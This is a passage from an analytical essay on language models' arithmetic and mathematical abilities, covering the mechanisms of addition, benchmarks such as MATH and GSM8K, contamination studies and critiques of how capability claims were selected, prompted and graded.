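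A pattern like this could be present without the model using it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J did. They changed the first number in a sum, replaced GPT-J's internal representation of the new number with what the helix formula predicted for the original one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21 units at the most responsive layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real representation of the original number. A standard statistical summary with the same number of components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix therefore contained most of the information that GPT-J was using.

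Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues give a different account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They describe a "bag of heuristics", in which separate neurons, the small computing units of the network, each react to a simple feature of a problem and raise the scores of certain answers. For instance, they class one neuron as responding to results from 4 to 6, and the answer it promotes most is 5. For 56 + 97, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 150 and 160, while another raises the scores of answers ending in 3. Neither neuron can add, but both raise the score of 153, the correct answer.

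The two accounts may be more similar than they sound. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to the total. A neuron that responds at every tenth value looks much like a rule for answers with a certain last digit. They could not isolate how the model combines the positions of two numbers into the position of their total, and such heuristics might do this. They also said that models might use other methods alongside the clock, especially Llama, where the helix for the total had less influence on the answer.

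On either account, these models can compute answers without having seen them. But neither procedure is the method taught in school, and both have a limited range. The analyses cover problems in which each number and the answer are single tokens. Representing the numbers from 0 to 99 as a set of circles and a line does not give a model a way to line up two 40-digit numbers or pass a carry from one token to the next, so a model could add short numbers by calculation and still fail on long ones.

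### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could add numbers of increasing length. The team, all at Google, also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random sums of two numbers of that length and asked for "just the answer". They graded leniently, counting a response as correct if any number in it was the right answer.

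Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes than the others and still solved most of the longest sums. Other prompts did not significantly improve the results. The newest models tested date from August 2025, so the test does not show how well later models add.

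Bie and colleagues could explain most of the wrong answers by two kinds of mistake. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5679006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned. They required six matching digits, which a random answer would produce only about once in 50,000 cases.

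The other mistake, which they call a close carry error, occurs when a column total is close to the point where a carry becomes necessary. In 231 + 468, the tens add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 699. A model that carries anyway begins its answer with 7. In 231 + 478, the tens add up to 10, so 1 carries and the answer is 709. A model that omits the carry begins its answer with 6.

Misalignments and close carry errors together made up 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while misalignment was the most common error in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

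Brown and colleagues gave no counts of GPT-3's missed carries, but counts for newer models suggest that those models calculate in an unusual way. If a model used the school method and forgot carries at random, only about a fifth of the forgotten carries would follow a column total of exactly 10, because totals from 11 to 19 also require a carry. Bie and colleagues found that errors were much more frequent next to totals of 9 and 10 than with any other combination. This pattern fits a model that writes from left to right and estimates whether the next column will carry, because such an estimate is most likely to be wrong near the boundary between 9 and 10.

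Tokenisation partly explains misalignment. GPT-5's tokeniser splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with one or two digits left over if the length is not a multiple of three. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when no digits were left over, so it sometimes did better on a longer sum than on a slightly shorter one. Misalignments in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same three-digit cycle. Regular tokens do not eliminate misalignment, however. The Gemini models and Google's smaller Gemma 3 appear to read every digit as a separate token, and such models tended to misalign more often overall.

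For close carries, Bie and colleagues proposed a simple model. Suppose that a sum contains n borderline columns and that the language model makes a mistake at each of them with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a correct answer is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

A column is borderline if its total, including any carry from the right, is 9 or 10. Whether or not there is a carry, 19 of the 100 possible digit pairs give such a total, so about 19 per cent of columns are borderline. A 40-digit sum therefore has about 7.6 of them. With an error rate of 1 per cent at each, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99 to the power of 7.6, or about 93 per cent. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance falls to 68 per cent at 40 digits and 38 per cent at 100, but it is still 97 per cent at three digits, so a test of short sums would hardly reveal the flaw.

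To test the independence assumption, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of these columns each model got past before its first mistake. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3, but several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last borderline column than the formula predicts.

This pattern is better evidence of a general procedure than the paper's emphasis on failure suggests. There are roughly 10⁸⁰ pairs of 40-digit numbers, so no model can have stored a useful share of the answers. A model that gets many such sums right, and otherwise fails at a fairly steady rate in a recognisable kind of column, is doing something that applies across positions and lengths, though not reliably. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found "reliable implementations for addition", and their data support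 this. Their remark that AI systems "fail to keep pace with kindergartners" goes too far, since kindergartners do not add 20-digit numbers.

GPT-3 scored 80.2 per cent on three-digit additions, 25.5 per cent on four-digit additions and about 10 per cent on five-digit additions. If it had used one procedure with a constant risk of error per digit, its score would have fallen only to about 75 per cent at four digits and 69 per cent at five. The steeper fall suggests that its way of adding was largely tied to short numbers, as in the small models that Lee and colleagues trained. An irregular division of longer numbers into tokens might also have contributed.

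With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate at all but the shortest lengths, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. The remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. These answers are relevant to whether the product can add, but they are almost no evidence of whether the language model can add by itself.

### The comparison with people

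People know how to add, even though hardly anyone could add two 40-digit numbers in their head. This is a good objection to treating errors on long sums as proof that a model has no method. A person can know a procedure perfectly and still lose track partway through, and the steady rate of close carry errors looks more like slips in applying a method than the lack of one.

Comparing the model to a person doing mental arithmetic is too generous, because people who add in their heads struggle mainly to remember the digits, while a language model always has both numbers in its input, along with the digits of the answer it has already written. It is more like a person who has both numbers in front of them and must write the total from left to right without notes. This is tedious but possible. At each column, the person checks whether the next column to the right will carry, and looks further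 along only if its digits add up to exactly 9. A careful person would probably make few carrying errors but might well misalign the digits, since the prompt gives the numbers one after the other and not in columns.

The comparison also depends on how the models perform when they can write out their working. With pencil and paper, a person who can add three-digit numbers can add 40-digit ones. Lee and colleagues' small models could not extend addition to longer numbers even when they wrote out every step, but their training data contained no longer numbers and no other text. Bie and colleagues' experiment does not settle the question for the larger models because it asked for the answer alone. Some of these models can also produce hidden reasoning before they reply, and Bie and colleagues do not state how much of it they allowed, so it is unclear which models could work through the sums before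 answering.

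## From arithmetic to mathematics: word problems, competitions and proofs

GPT-3's arithmetic scores gave little idea of how it would do in most other mathematics, where the hard part is working out what to calculate. In arithmetic problems, the calculation is already given. Within a year and a half of GPT-3's release, two teams had tested it on problems that required it to work out the calculation itself, and it did badly on both sets.

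### GPT-3 on competition and school problems

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and must work out how many different groups of two he can choose. The difficulty is in seeing that he can take either two yellow marbles, which gives one group, or two marbles of different colours, which gives six. The only sum is then 1 + 6 = 7.

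The team put eight solved problems in GPT-3's prompt, with answers but no working. They scored its final answers by exact match, allowing for different ways of writing the same expression. GPT-3, which had got every two-digit addition right, solved 5.2 per cent. A version of GPT-2 solved 5.4 per cent after training on millions of mathematics exercises and then on problems from MATH itself. It had 0.1 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size. Six university students who tried 20 of the problems in an hour, calculating by hand, got between 40 and 90 per cent right.

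Size seemed to help very little. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.9 per cent, only 1.5 points more than the one with 0.1 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if this trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 per cent, which they called impractical. Their figure can be reproduced from the two GPT-2 scores, which differ by about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. This is a very long extrapolation from a trend measured over little more than one tenfold increase. But the forecast was conditional, and they concluded from it that progress would require new methods and not just larger models.

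Results on school word problems were similar. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on 7,500 of the problems and gave the models a calculator because they often made arithmetic errors.

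Even so, the largest model made many mistakes. In one problem, a kennel has three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3, and the task is to work out how much food it needs for a week. The fine-tuned GPT-3 multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, added the results and answered 56 instead of 147. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had left out the number of dogs. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model fine-tuned in this way would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80 per cent of the problems.

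### Written steps and mathematical text

The first large improvement came from having models write out their working before answering. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems. The same model solved 20.6 per cent when it wrote a full solution first.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of improvement without fine-tuning. The researchers put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with the reasoning that led to its answer. The GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 15.6 to 46.9 per cent. The paper labels this model GPT-3, but it was a later version with extra training in following instructions,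 so these are not the scores of the 2020 GPT-3.

One possible explanation is that writing more tokens gives a model more computation before it answers. To test this, researchers had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. It scored 6.4 per cent, about the same as with ordinary prompts (6.5 per cent), while writing out the reasoning raised its score to 14.3 per cent. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either (6.1 per cent). So the content of the steps mattered, and it had to come before the answer.

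Arithmetic mistakes explained few of the remaining failures. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to redo the arithmetic in the written solutions, PaLM's score rose only from 56.9 to 58.6 per cent, and text-davinci-002's from 46.9 to 49.6. Written steps did not help every model. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that writing out steps lowered the score of their largest GPT-2 on MATH from 6.9 to 5.3 per cent, perhaps because early mistakes derailed the later steps. Written-out reasoning later became an example in the dispute over emergent abilities because its benefit appeared only in large models.

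The next improvement came from the training text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a set of three PaLM models trained further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, with the formulas left intact. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems that each model solved. All of them wrote out their working without a calculator or other tool.

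| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

For the last column, each model attempted every problem 64 or 256 times, and the most common final answer counted as its answer. This works because correct attempts usually agree, while wrong ones tend to split the vote among many different answers.

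Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a score of 40 per cent would take 10³⁵ parameters. Fifteen months later, a model with 62 billion, about a third of GPT-3's size, scored 43.4 per cent. Their forecast was still fairly accurate about the effect of size alone. Their line gives about 10 per cent for a model with 540 billion parameters, the size of PaLM, which scored 8.8. The PaLM scores rise more steeply with size than the GPT-2 scores, and a line through the smallest and largest PaLM models reaches 40 per cent at about 10¹⁹ parameters. A model that size would also be far too large to build, but the two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁶, which shows how unreliable such extrapolations are. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that new methods were necessary, though the methods arrived sooner than their paper might have led a reader to expect.

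Minerva was still unreliable at arithmetic. The largest version got more than 80 per cent of ten-digit additions right but only a little over 20 per cent of 18-digit ones. It nonetheless solved half of the MATH problems by majority vote. GPT-3, by contrast, had scored well on short sums but solved almost no competition problems.

### Checking many attempts

A majority vote can be taken without knowing the right answer. Some researchers instead count a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts is correct, which gives much higher scores. By that measure the 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved 84.5 per cent of the MATH problems with 256 attempts at each, about twice its score by majority vote. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at problems where only one of the 256 attempts was right, and estimated that about 30 per cent of those answers came from faulty reasoning. They estimated that the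 score would be more than 68 per cent without such cases. A user would need some way of recognising the correct attempt to get even that score from the model.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, called a verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They used a fine-tuned model to generate 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On new problems, the verifier picked one of 100 solutions. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger. Choosing from more than 400 solutions made the results worse, apparently because a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

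Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of label to train the model that writes the solutions. The model attempts problems with known answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. Mathematics suits this method because a computer can check a final answer with little computation, so developers can train on a very large number of attempts. Developers have used it in training what they call reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply.

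Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that labelling solutions by their final answer also rewards those that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. To see how often this happened, Lewkowycz and colleagues read Minerva's solutions to 100 MATH problems. About 8 per cent of the correct answers overall rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, but 30 per cent did at the highest level of difficulty. The second figure is rough, since they read only 20 solutions at that level and few of them can have had the right answer. Still, a correct answer is probably the weakest evidence of a correct solution on the hardest problems, where people would most like to trust the score.

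A model can write and run a program, or send a question to a mathematical system such as WolframAlpha, and the calculation will almost always be correct. But the model still has to translate the problem correctly. In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis describes tests of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, connected to WolframAlpha. It correctly found the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones has an inverse modulo 2. However, it wrongly answered that two people could not each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other, although the lake is long enough for this.

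### New problems and altered problems

By June 2024, the best models solved more than 95 per cent of GSM8K problems. The problems and their solutions had been on the web since 2021, so contamination might explain some of this success. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind. People wrote all of them without help from a language model, and the team initially kept the set private.

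A lower score on new problems could mean only that the new problems are harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched the new problems to those in GSM8K by number of steps and size of answer. They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four old and one new, and asked them to find the new one. The participants picked correctly 21.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, against 4.1 old ones, so the new set was if anything a little easier.

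The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Each set had more than a thousand questions, so chance could explain a difference of three or four points but is unlikely to explain one of eight. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new set at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the GSM8K questions also tended to show a larger drop, which suggests that they had seen some of those questions in training.

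The leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that these models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. More careful filtering of the training data could also explain the result, but they doubted this because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one model. Even the models with large drops were not relying only on memorization. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

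Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered old problems instead of writing new ones. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and used a computer to vary the names and numbers, generating 50 versions of each question. This gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, each requiring the same reasoning as the originals. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

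The models' scores varied between versions of the test, with Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores, for example, more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but with only 100 questions in a test, scores vary widely by chance. A model with an 80 per cent chance of solving each question would typically show a range of about 18 points over 50 tests. The variation does show that these models can solve a question with one set of numbers and fail with another. Somebody with a secure grasp of the method would rarely do that, but it doesn't follow that the models have no method.

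The comparison with the original questions is more informative. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was above the middle of the range for the altered versions, as one would expect if the originals had been in the training data. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most models would score higher on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers in a similar range to limit this problem. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b.

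The researchers also made the questions longer. Scores fell as they added clauses that the solution had to take into account, which is unsurprising, since every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Adding a single clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer, such as a remark in a counting problem that some of the objects are small, also lowered the scores of all the leading models they tested, by 65 per cent in the worst case. Giving the models worked examples with similar distractions did not fix the problem.

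From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The models' errors on questions with irrelevant clauses are good evidence that they relied on a habit of using every number given, which usually works in school problems. People who have sat many school tests may well have the same habit, so a fair comparison would need human scores on the altered questions. A model that only matched problems to stored solutions should also have done much worse than GPT-4o did when the names and numbers changed. Together, the two studies support the narrower conclusion that some of the GSM8K scores of 2024 were several points too high and even good models were easy to mislead, but most of the measured ability carried over to problems the models had not seen.

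### An assessment from 2023

Davis wrote that as of May 2023 no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems, and in December he said the same of problems like his two examples. In one example, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, she gives him back half of her pennies, and the question is how much money he has now. George can make 31 cents only with a quarter and six pennies. Harriet then has ten pennies and returns five, which leaves George with 66 cents. The arithmetic is trivial, but a solver has to keep track of who owns which coins.

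As evidence, Davis described some informal tests of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that used GPT-4. In one, four children had 5, 2, 3 and 2 marbles. The chatbot listed these numbers correctly but gave their total as 11 instead of 12. In another, it was asked for the second letter of the sixth word in a sentence. The word was "but", and it answered "h". A few failures like these are enough to refute the claim that a system is reliable, but they do not show how often it fails. GSM8K and GSM1k measure the frequency better, though few of their problems depend as much on an understanding of objects, time and space as those that interested Davis. The high scores of 2024 therefore narrow his claim but do not quite contradict it, since he was describing the systems of 2023.

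Davis warned that it "is not a safe assumption" that a technology that cannot reliably count to six will have little effect on mathematical research. He pointed out that the best chess programs play very good chess even though they cannot discuss an article in a chess journal. He doubted that a lack of common sense would stop AI from constructing formal proofs in pure mathematics, but expected it to matter more in applied work, in teaching and perhaps in reading proofs written by people.

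### From final answers to proofs

GSM8K and MATH test only the final answer, whereas the result of mathematical research is usually a proof. In May 2023, Davis asked Bing Chat to prove Fermat's little theorem by induction. The theorem states that if a prime number p does not divide a whole number a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The chatbot's proof had the right general form, but partway through it claimed that p − 1 is divisible by p, which is never true. It ended with a remainder of 2 and said it had proved the theorem. Davis thought the chatbot would not have made either mistake in isolation. He blamed the way language models write, one token after another, without planning ahead or going back to correct errors.

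One remedy is to have the model write its proof in a formal language, so that a program such as Isabelle can check every step. If the proof passes, its conclusion follows from its assumptions, however the model found it. But somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Davis describes an experiment in which language models translated competition problems for Isabelle entirely correctly about 25 per cent of the time.

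In one problem from that experiment, two people meet halfway between their positions on a map and walk 5 units up to a friend. In the model's version, the distances from their starting points to the friend add up to 5. This is false, because one of them starts 22 units away from the friend, but the researchers had marked the translation as correct. A formal check moves the risk of error from the proof to the statement. This helps a great deal, since the statement is usually much shorter, but a person has to read it carefully.

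In February 2026, Bie and colleagues opened their study of addition errors with a list of language models' successes in mathematics. Models from Google and OpenAI had won medals in international competitions by developing proofs for new problems in algebra, geometry and analysis. Researchers had used models to find lemmas, the intermediate results in a longer proof, and to improve existing proofs. Mathematicians from graduate students to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, were using them on open problems. Bie and colleagues cited these successes as background and did not check them. They work at Google, whose models had won some of the medals.

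Competition medals are better evidence than a score on MATH in two respects. The problems are new, so a model cannot have seen the solutions in training. A lucky guess is also unlikely to pass as a proof, provided that competent people or a formal checker go through it. Research results need further checking, because a correct proof may prove something less interesting than the announcement suggests, or something already published. Bie and colleagues found it surprising that models with such achievements still failed at long addition, since people learn arithmetic first and build on it. Minerva had shown the same mismatch in 2022, so it is probably a mistake to expect models to acquire abilities in the order schools teach them.

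### Whether later success vindicates the claims made for GPT-3

In 2020, the LessWrong user dmtea forecast that a model ten to a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would use calculus. In one sense, this came true at a smaller scale than forecast. The largest Minerva model, about three times the size of GPT-3, found the speed of a moving particle by taking a derivative, with four solved problems in its prompt.

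But dmtea had expected more parameters to be enough, and the Minerva results suggest otherwise. PaLM had as many parameters as the largest Minerva model but solved only 8.8 per cent of the MATH problems, while Minerva solved 33.6 per cent in a single attempt. The smallest Minerva model, with about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, solved 14.1 per cent, more than either GPT-3 or PaLM. Unlike those two models, it had been trained on a large amount of mathematical text. The success of dmtea's forecast is therefore poor support for dmtea's view of why the models improve.

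Defenders of the early claims could reply, with some justification, that GPT-3 had more ability than its prompts brought out. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and added a calculator and a verifier to choose among 100 solutions, and the resulting system solved about 55 per cent of the GSM8K problems. The 7,500 problems used for fine-tuning were a tiny amount of text compared with GPT-3's original training data, so the fine-tuning probably built on what the model had already learned. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-3 on written-out additions also supports this view.

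That supports the claim that GPT-3 was a good starting point for a system that could do school mathematics, but not the claim that GPT-3 could already do mathematics in 2020. The arithmetic test could not have distinguished between the two claims, because GPT-3 would have scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition whether or not anyone later found a way to make it, or a successor, solve the problem about Tom's marbles.

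## How selection, prompting and grading distorted other capability claims

Testers of arithmetic and word problems usually fix the questions in advance, and a computer can grade the answers. Many other claims about language models depended more on people's choices, such as which examples to print, how to word a prompt, when to stop trying and what to accept as correct. Poor choices of this kind distorted several well-known claims, made by both critics of the models and enthusiasts.

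### Which examples reached the reader

GPT-3's fluent prose led many people to see it as a step towards general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded the company Robust AI, and Ernest Davis disputed this in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. They wrote the beginnings of short stories that call for common sense and printed GPT-3's continuations. In one story, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 continued with you sawing the door in half.

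The article gave six such failures. Marcus and Davis concluded from them that GPT-3 had major problems in every domain of reasoning they tested. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests. They published all 157 results separately.

In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis reported that they designed the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of it. The remaining tests produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers that they called flawed. They rightly described these numbers as "essentially meaningless". If the dropped prompts had led to another 157 tests, all successful, the success rate would have been 73 per cent instead of 45.

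The full list also shows how much the article depended on its choice of continuations. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, once at temperature 0, which makes GPT-3 always pick the most probable token, and once at settings that leave more to chance. For at least two of the article's six failures, Marcus and Davis graded the other run of the same prompt a success. GPT-3 sawed the door in half at temperature 0, but at the other settings it proposed taking the table apart. In a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, one run drifted into a remark about cremation companies, while the other sensibly had the cigarette butt get stuck in the glass. The article printed the failed run in both cases. GPT-3 failed the grape juice test at both settings, however.

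In the first 45 tests on the list, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 at temperature 0 but in only 2 of 22 at the other settings. Part of the reason for this gap may be that Marcus and Davis graded the whole continuation, and a longer or less predictable continuation gives a model more chances to go wrong. In one story, someone has put a sack of potatoes on top of the flour. GPT-3's continuation correctly had the potatoes moved but added that somebody had stolen the butter, and Marcus and Davis counted it as a failure.

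Marcus and Davis also graded the answers themselves, and some of their decisions could have gone the other way. They marked one continuation as a failure because, they said, nobody in a restaurant would do what its diner does, which is ask to share a neighbour's spoon when he has none. But they passed one in which a paper napkin falls apart in a glass of lemonade and the narrator has to "use my fingers to get the sugar off my hands".

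Enthusiasts also selected examples, usually ones that made GPT-3 look good. In the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, one participant conceded that people like to share good samples but complained that "critics like to share bad samples even more". They pointed out that at temperature 0 GPT-3 repeats the same wrong answer every time, even if it would nearly always give the right one when it generated several answers and ranked them. The door may be an example of this, though temperature 0 mostly helped in the first 45 of Marcus and Davis's tests.

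The published tests are good evidence that GPT-3 could not be trusted with everyday reasoning in 2020. They do not show how often it failed, and later models' scores on them would not fairly measure progress. Marcus and Davis warned researchers against using them that way.

### Rewording a prompt after a failure

Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to reply that a better prompt would have produced the right answer, and they wrote one themselves. They introduced the juice story by explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others harmless, and ended it with a choice between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". GPT-3 then correctly chose the safe one.

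This reply has a good argument behind it. A correct answer to an open question must come from the prompt, from luck or from something the model learned in training. If the prompt does not give the answer away and a lucky guess is very unlikely, training is the only explanation left. A failure has many more possible causes. The model may lack the ability, misread the task, continue in the wrong genre or happen to pick a token early on that leads the text astray. In the juice story, a cold that stops you from smelling your drink sounds like the set-up for a poisoning, so a sudden death is a fairly natural way to continue the story, even though it is a poor prediction about grape juice. Marcus and Davis had also written many of the prompts in the second person because AI Dungeon works better that way, which made the prompts look more like scenes from a game.

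In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) found that the standard way of prompting GPT-3 could hide what it had learned. They reported that the model could do significantly better with a well-written prompt containing no examples than with a prompt containing several.

However, the argument for rewording depends on how easily the model could have guessed. If a guess has probability g of being right and somebody tries k different prompts, then the chance of at least one correct answer by luck alone is

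1 − (1 − g)ᵏ

provided that the guesses are independent. For a question with two options, five prompts give a 97 per cent chance of a success. For the sum of two three-digit numbers, where a guess has at most about one chance in a thousand, even ten prompts give only about 1 per cent. One correct choice between "safe" and "dangerous" is therefore very weak evidence that GPT-3 knew anything about grape juice. A better test would run the same prompt again with bleach in place of the grape juice, to see whether the answer changed. In the original wording, GPT-3 did send the person who drank bleach to hospital at temperature 0, but it did the same to the one who drank grape juice, or worse.

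Marcus and Davis objected instead that users have "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will give the right answer. This is a strong point about reliability, because someone who needs the model's help usually doesn't know the answer, and so can't reword the prompt until the model gets it right. But it does not refute the claim that GPT-3 had learned the relevant facts. Developers can still use an ability that only some prompts bring out, by looking for better prompts or fine-tuning the model to use the ability more consistently.

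Marcus and Davis also concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". Their tests cannot support this, because a model with a patchy, inconsistently applied understanding of the world could have produced the same mixture of successes and failures.

### Who solved the university mathematics problems

In *A neural network solves, explains, and generates university math problems*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the much bolder claim that Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on computer code, automatically solved 81 per cent of university-level mathematics problems. Codex wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program's output counted as its answer. The team drew 25 random questions from each of seven courses, six at MIT and one at Columbia University, and 90 questions from the MATH collection of competition problems. On the course questions, Codex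 scored 71 per cent without examples and 81 per cent with them. A later version of GPT-3, which answered in words, scored 19 per cent without examples and 31 per cent when it had examples and wrote out its reasoning.

The paper's title ends "at human level", and MIT News repeated this description. Drori and colleagues asked students to rate questions, some of which Codex had written, but not to solve any, so their survey gives no human score to compare with the 81 per cent.

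Davis (2022), in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems*, called the system impressive but the description of it "very much overstated". He objected that the neural network did not do the mathematics. In his account, Codex turned each question into instructions for SymPy, a symbolic algebra package that experts had built by hand, and SymPy found the solution "in all cases". That is true of many of the problems, but "in all cases" is an overstatement, because the programs also used numerical packages and answered at least one probability question by simulating the situation many times. His broader point still holds, since the score measures a model combined with mathematical software, as does a score on an addition test when the model can run code. Davis also stressed that turning an English question into the right instructions is itself very difficult.

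He also objected that Drori and colleagues left out questions that contained images or required a proof. Proofs are a large part of university mathematics, and all seven courses are introductory, so 81 per cent is not a score for the subject as a whole.

The grading was also sometimes generous. One question asked for the derivative of (x² − 1)/(2x − 3) "using the definition of a derivative", which means working it out as a limit. Codex had SymPy differentiate the function directly instead. Another question asked whether a series converges. The program set up a calculation, then printed "The series converges" without using the result. This happened to be true, so a grader who looks only at the final answer would give full marks, although the program would have printed the same sentence for a series that diverges.

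Davis thought his last objection might be the most serious. Codex got solved examples only for questions it had failed without them, and he asked how the system detected those failures. He suspected that it checked its output against the recorded answers, which would be cheating "in the technical sense", though he did not accuse anyone of doing so deliberately. The published paper supports his suspicion. Drori and colleagues wrote that if the program did not output the correct answer, they added another solved example and tried again, and that up to five examples worked well.

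Because attempts stopped once an answer matched the key, some of the improvement could have come from having more attempts. After the first round, 29 per cent of the course questions were still unsolved. Five further attempts, each with an 8 per cent chance of success, would reduce this to 19 per cent, the same share that Drori and colleagues reported. The examples may have helped beyond providing extra attempts, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

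Drori (2023) later defended this approach in general terms in the slides for a talk. He argued that models should have the same ways of learning that people have, including examples, written reasoning and several attempts with self-correction. That is reasonable if the model has to notice its own errors, but it does not justify telling the model, or the program that runs it, which answers are wrong.

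The 71 per cent score does not depend on these retries and is still far above the GPT-3 model's score. The team also checked for contamination by including the Columbia course, whose materials were not online. The criticism therefore does not refute the finding that Codex can translate many standard exercises into working programs. However, the experiment did not test the separate claim that Codex could solve university mathematics at a human level.

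### The perfect score at MIT

In the same slides, from February 2023, Drori wrote that ChatGPT solved "only" a third of MIT's curriculum in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science, but that his team's methods solved all of it. The full claim appeared that June in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023), with Drori as the last of fifteen authors. The team collected 4,550 questions from problem sets and exams, tested GPT-4 on 288 that contained no images, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. It solved 90 per cent without examples, 93 per cent with examples, 95 per cent when it also wrote out its reasoning and 97 per cent when it criticised its own answers. When prompts also cast it as an expert in the subject, it solved every question.

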